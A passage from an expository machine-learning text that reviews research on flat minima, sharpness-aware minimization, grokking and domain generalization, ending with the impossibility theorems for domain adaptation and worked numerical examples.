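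Real training sets are finite and noisy, so the penalty also serves to limit overfitting. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) derives the best penalty when the numbers of inputs and examples are both large, and finds that it can be *negative* under either kind of shift, so that training should enlarge the weights. When the labelling rule changes, the sign depends on how the true source and target weights align with each other and with the variation in the inputs. In the noiseless example, suppose the target vector points the same way as $\theta^*$ but is 20% longer. The best $c$ is then 1.2, which requires $\beta=-1/6$. This raises $\kappa$ from $d$ to $1.2d$, so the best solution for that target is sharper than the one that fits the source perfectly.

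### Flat minima that overfit

The source domain is itself one possible target, so if flatness guaranteed low risk on every target, it would also guarantee low risk without any shift. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that flatness does not guarantee this, even for convex losses. A convex training loss has at most one valley, but many different weights can still fit the same sample perfectly.

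The argument uses a very strict definition of flatness, in which a minimum has flatness radius $\rho_0$ if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance $\rho_0$ of it. The argument does not rely on rescaling tricks, because two such regions of equal radius are equally flat by almost any measure.

To see how a flat minimum can overfit, let each of $n$ training examples be a random string of $2^n$ zeros and ones, $z_1,z_2,\dots$, which determines which weights matter for that example. There is one further weight, $w_0$, that always matters. The loss is

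$$\ell_w(z)=\tfrac12\left[\sqrt{w_0^2+\sum_{i=1}^{2^n}z_iw_i^2}-\rho_0\right]_+^2,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. With ten examples there are 1,024 ordinary weights, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of not mattering in any of them. The chance that at least one such weight exists is about 63%. Setting it to 1 and all others to 0 gives zero training loss, and the loss remains zero within the whole radius $\rho_0$. On new examples, however, that weight matters half the time. With $\rho_0=0.1$, the loss is then 0.405, the highest that weights of length at most 1 can produce, and the population risk is about 0.2.

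If $w_0=\rho_0$ and every other weight is 0, the loss is zero on every possible example, so this solution generalizes perfectly. But it is sharp, because the loss starts to rise as soon as $w_0$ increases.

The sharp minimum, however, lies on the edge of a flat region around the all-zero weights, which also generalize perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that flatness fails to distinguish good minima from bad ones, not that flat minima are worse. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether a problem exists in which every flat minimum generalizes badly.

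### Algorithms that find the bad minimum

An algorithm might still avoid the bad flat minima in practice. To test this, Schliserman and colleagues first analyse gradient descent on the worst loss within radius $\rho$, using the true worst perturbation instead of SAM's approximation. Take a loss whose gradient changes by at most as much as the weights do, a step size $\eta\le1/4$ and $T$ steps. If training starts at distance $D$ from a minimum with flatness radius $\rho_0$, the average $\bar w$ of the weights over training satisfies

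$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\widehat{\mathcal{L}}_S(\bar w+\Delta)\le\frac{D^2}{\eta T}+4\max\{\rho-\rho_0,0\}^2.$$

If $\rho$ is at most $\rho_0$, the worst-case training loss falls in proportion to $1/T$, as fast as gradient descent reduces a smooth loss, even though the worst-case loss can have kinks.

For some problems, however, the population risk is at least of order $\eta^2(\rho-\rho_0)^2T$. With $\eta=1/4$, $T=10{,}000$, $\rho=0.30$, $\rho_0=0.26$ and $D=1$, the worst-case training loss is at most 0.007, but the lower bound on the population risk is 1, up to an unstated constant. The proof constructs a problem in which every step moves the algorithm in a new direction that the training data do not penalize. Each step has length $\eta(\rho-\rho_0)=0.01$, and because the steps are perpendicular, 10,000 of them end a distance of 1 from the start.

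SAM reduces the ordinary training loss at the same rate, but on some problems it converges to a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists. Its population risk can also reach order $\eta^2\rho^2T$ on problems where $\rho_0=0$. SAM's uphill step always has length $\rho$, however small the gradient, so a tiny slope in a useless direction can produce a full-sized perturbation.

For both algorithms there is an upper bound too. With $n$ steps on $n$ examples, a step size of constant order and $\rho$ close enough to $\rho_0$, the expected population risk is at most of order

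$$\frac1n+\rho^2n.$$

Ordinary gradient descent achieves the first term alone. The second term is larger than the first unless $\rho\le1/n$, which for 10,000 examples means a radius of at most 0.0001.

These are worst-case results from extreme constructions. The first construction needs $2^n+1$ weights, so 50 training examples require more than $10^{15}$, and the constructions for the two algorithms need about $T$ times as many. The lower bounds also require particular step sizes and a radius larger than the flatness radius. The results are little evidence of how often SAM fails on photographs, but they rule out any general guarantee that depends only on training loss and flatness, without the number of weights or some other property of the problem. The PAC-Bayes bound behind SAM is consistent with this, because its sampling term grows with the number of weights and makes the bound vacuous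 here.

### Memorization in flat regions

Small transformers trained on arithmetic are a less artificial case. They often fit their training examples quickly, perform poorly on new ones for thousands of epochs, and then suddenly generalize, which is called *grokking*. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, used grokking to test whether flatness causes the sudden improvement. The task was addition modulo 97 or 113 (60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97). Harwani trained networks with one or two layers on 30% of the number pairs, using SAM, weight decay, both or neither.

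None of the 180 runs with SAM alone reached 99% validation accuracy, at any of nine radii. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% did. These are the averages over five seeds for a one-layer network and modulus 113:

| Training | Runs that generalized | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness (low = flat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 0.0021 | 48.0 |
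| SAM alone, radius 0.01 | 0 of 5 | 0.0007 | 8.8 |
| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 0.0547 | 9.2 |

The networks that generalized were about 80 times sharper, measured by the largest eigenvalue, than the ones trained with SAM, which got only 31% of new sums right. Measured by relative flatness, the networks trained with weight decay and those trained with SAM were about equally flat, and both were much flatter than the networks trained without regularization. Neither measure separates the networks that generalized from those that memorized.

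SAM helped once weight decay was present, cutting the number of epochs before generalization by up to a factor of four. Each SAM update requires two gradient computations, so the saving in computation is at most about a factor of two. The benefit declined when the radius was too large.

To explain the results, Harwani compares two small ReLU networks that fit the same data. The inputs are strings of $d$ values, each $-1$ or $1$, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The memorizing network has one unit per training example and outputs zero for any other input. The generalizing network has one unit for each combination of the first few values and is correct on every input. The trace of the Hessian is the same for both, but with enough training examples the generalizing network has smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

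With ten values per input, 100 training examples and all weights on the simplest scale, one can compute other measures for these networks too:

| | Memorizing | Generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 4 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 12 | 12 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.12 | at least 1 |
| Squared size of the weights | 9,200 | 16 |
| Relative flatness of the outer weights | 100 | 4 |

The memorizing network is flatter than the generalizing network when flatness is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. Its units never share an example, so its curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, while the generalizing network's curvature is concentrated in a few. The generalizing network scores better on relative flatness, but only because that measure includes the size of the weights.

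The largest eigenvalues also cast doubt on the explanation for SAM's speed. Harwani shows that SAM makes a memorizing solution unstable at a lower curvature than ordinary gradient descent does, so training can escape it sooner. But at the same scale, the generalizing solution's largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the memorizing one's, so SAM would destabilize it as well. The argument explains why training leaves the memorizing solution, but not why it stays at the generalizing one.

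These runs show that low curvature was not enough for generalization, but they are weaker evidence on whether it is necessary. Han and colleagues had earlier used relative flatness to conclude that it is required, and Harwani concedes that the new results don't necessarily contradict theirs. The claim about weight size is also limited, because other researchers have found generalizing solutions with much larger weights under a different optimizer.

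### Flat on the source, sharp on the target

Under domain shift, low curvature on the source can mean that the source data contain no information about some weights. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the correct rule is $y=x_1$, and $x_2$ is zero in every source example. The source loss does not depend on $w_2$, so it is flat in that direction. If $w_2$ starts at 0.1, plain gradient descent leaves it there because the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is zero. SAM does too, since its uphill step also leaves $w_2$ unchanged. If $x_2$ has variance 100 in the target domain, the target curvature along $w_2$ is 100, and the leftover weight adds $\tfrac12\cdot100\cdot0.1^2=0.5$ to the target loss. Weight decay would have prevented this by shrinking $w_2$ to zero.

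Shin, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization*, measure such mismatches between loss landscapes. They find the largest difference between the source loss and the loss on another domain within the part of the learned weights' neighbourhood where the source loss hardly changes. In the example with $w_2$, this difference grows with the size of the neighbourhood, even though the source loss stays constant along $w_2$. In their experiments on PACS, SAM and its variants did little to reduce the mismatch.

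Their remedy is to alter the source images in the direction that most increases the mismatch, then train on the altered images. They claim that training can reduce every term in their bound, unlike the usual bound for SAM, where the divergence is fixed. But the mismatch in their bound is a maximum over all domains, including the unknown target. Altered photographs are a reasonable substitute for the target if it is close to the photographs, but nothing in the training data shows whether it is.

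### Flat for the average, steep for each domain

With several source domains, the same difficulty can arise within the training data. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes *fake flat minima*, where the combined loss is flat although each domain's loss is sharp. For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$, and its losses on two domains are $|w-1|$ and $|w+1|$. The average loss is 1 for every $w$ from $-1$ to $1$, so it is flat around $w=0$, but moving $w$ within this range raises one domain's loss by as much as it lowers the other's.

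In the paper's two-weight example, both SAM and ordinary stochastic gradient descent ended in a "fake flat" region, where the combined loss was flat but not every domain's loss was. Loss plots for a ResNet-50 trained with SAM on PACS also showed a flat combined loss and sharper losses for the individual domains, though the plots cover only two random directions in weight space. On DomainNet, moving the weights up the gradient of the combined loss raised some domains' losses a lot and others' hardly at all. The paper's method therefore climbs the gradient of one domain after another before each update.

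In the example with $|w-1|$ and $|w+1|$, the average loss is flat because the slopes of the two losses cancel, and neither domain is near its own minimum. This cancellation can't happen when the weights are at a minimum for every domain. Each domain's Hessian then has no negative eigenvalues, so with $K$ equally weighted domains, the largest eigenvalue of the average Hessian is at least $1/K$ of the largest for any single domain. With three source domains, for example, the largest curvature of the combined loss is at least a third of any single domain's. Fake flat minima are therefore mainly a risk when the domains' gradients point in different directions, which an engineer can check by computing each domain's gradient separately.

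### Spurious features

A network can also be flat on all its source domains because it relies on a feature that happens to match the label there, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. Suppose the useful feature equals the label $y$, which is $-1$ or $1$, and the spurious feature equals $10y$ in every source example. The weights $(1,0)$ use only the useful feature, and $(0,0.1)$ only the spurious one. Both fit the source perfectly.

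Under squared error the Hessian does not depend on the weights, so its trace is 101 at both solutions. Relative flatness is $1\cdot101=101$ for the useful feature and $0.01\cdot101\approx1$ for the spurious one, because a large feature needs only a small weight. In a target domain where the spurious feature has the wrong sign half the time, the model that uses it is wrong on half the examples, while the other model is still always right. Choosing the lower relative flatness therefore picks the wrong model, as does weight decay. Normalizing each feature by its spread, as the reparameterization-invariant version of relative flatness does, gives both models the same value. This removes the bias toward the spurious feature but still does not identify the better model.

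Noise can make the problem worse. In the synthetic test that Zou and colleagues used to compare bounds, the average of the 100 useful features gives the wrong label about 16% of the time. The average of the spurious features is wrong on only 10% of the training data but 50% of the target data. Training error alone therefore favours the spurious rule, even before flatness is considered. A similar effect may explain why the flatter BERT models tended to make more errors on the word-overlap part of HANS.

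### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method, including a better statistic or a cleverer use of the source data, can detect these failures without assumptions about the target. Their results cover every learning algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, which is more data than domain generalization provides.

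Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation concern three assumptions: the divergence between the source and target input distributions is small; the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target risk that one model can reach, is small; and the correct label for a given input is the same in both domains, which is known as *covariate shift*. The first two together are enough for learning to succeed. The theorems show that neither of these two can be dropped, even if covariate shift holds.

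A small divergence is not enough, as an example with 2,000 points on a line shows. The odd-numbered points are the source domain and the even-numbered points are the target. Each model switches its answer at a single threshold, so two models disagree on an interval. The shares of the two domains that fall in any interval differ by at most 0.001, so the divergence is small. Every source point has the label 0, but the target points could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. Both cases are compatible with covariate shift because the domains have no points in common.

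A learner receives the same data in both cases. If the model it returns predicts 1 on 30% of the target points, its error is 30% for one possible target and 70% for the other. The two errors add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The theorem holds for samples of any size. For every learner, there is a labelling for which the target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

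A small joint error is not enough either. Suppose 1% of the source inputs lie in a region that contains all the target inputs, again with source and target points alternating. The target labels can then be all 0 or all 1 with little effect on the joint error. In the construction by Ben-David and colleagues, whichever labelling is correct, some threshold rule is right on the whole target and wrong on at most 2% of the source, but the learner cannot tell which rule that is.

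The paper also examines reweighting, a popular method that uses unlabelled target data to give more weight to the source examples that resemble the target. In one example, ordinary training has a target error of 100% and reweighting brings it close to 0. When only the target labels change, ordinary training does very well and reweighting has a target error close to 100%. The divergence is identical in the two cases, and the joint error is small in both.

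These theorems apply to sharpness-based bounds because the training loss, the Hessian, relative flatness and every other quantity computed from the source data and the trained weights are the same for both possible targets. A bound that uses only these quantities and is valid for both targets must therefore be at least 50%. Adding unlabelled target inputs does not lower this minimum, since they are also the same for both targets.

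Without information about the target inputs, a bound has to cover every possible target, which makes it vacuous for any classifier that ever makes a mistake, however flat the minimum. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of photographs, a target domain could consist entirely of photographs from that 1%, with their labels unchanged, and the classifier would be wrong on all of them.

Both theorems depend on choosing the worst labelling, and labels that alternate between neighbouring points are contrived. Assuming that similar inputs have the same label, as the feature-robustness theorem does near the training examples, rules out such a labelling. But the assumption does not help when the target lies far from the training data.

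Changes in the labelling rule require a separate assumption, such as Cha and colleagues' assumption of a single labelling function. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing that aligning the features of the two domains does not replace such an assumption.

Domain adaptation can be hard even under strong assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume that the domains are closely related and that a small class of models contains a perfect one for the target. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect, but none are available in domain generalization.
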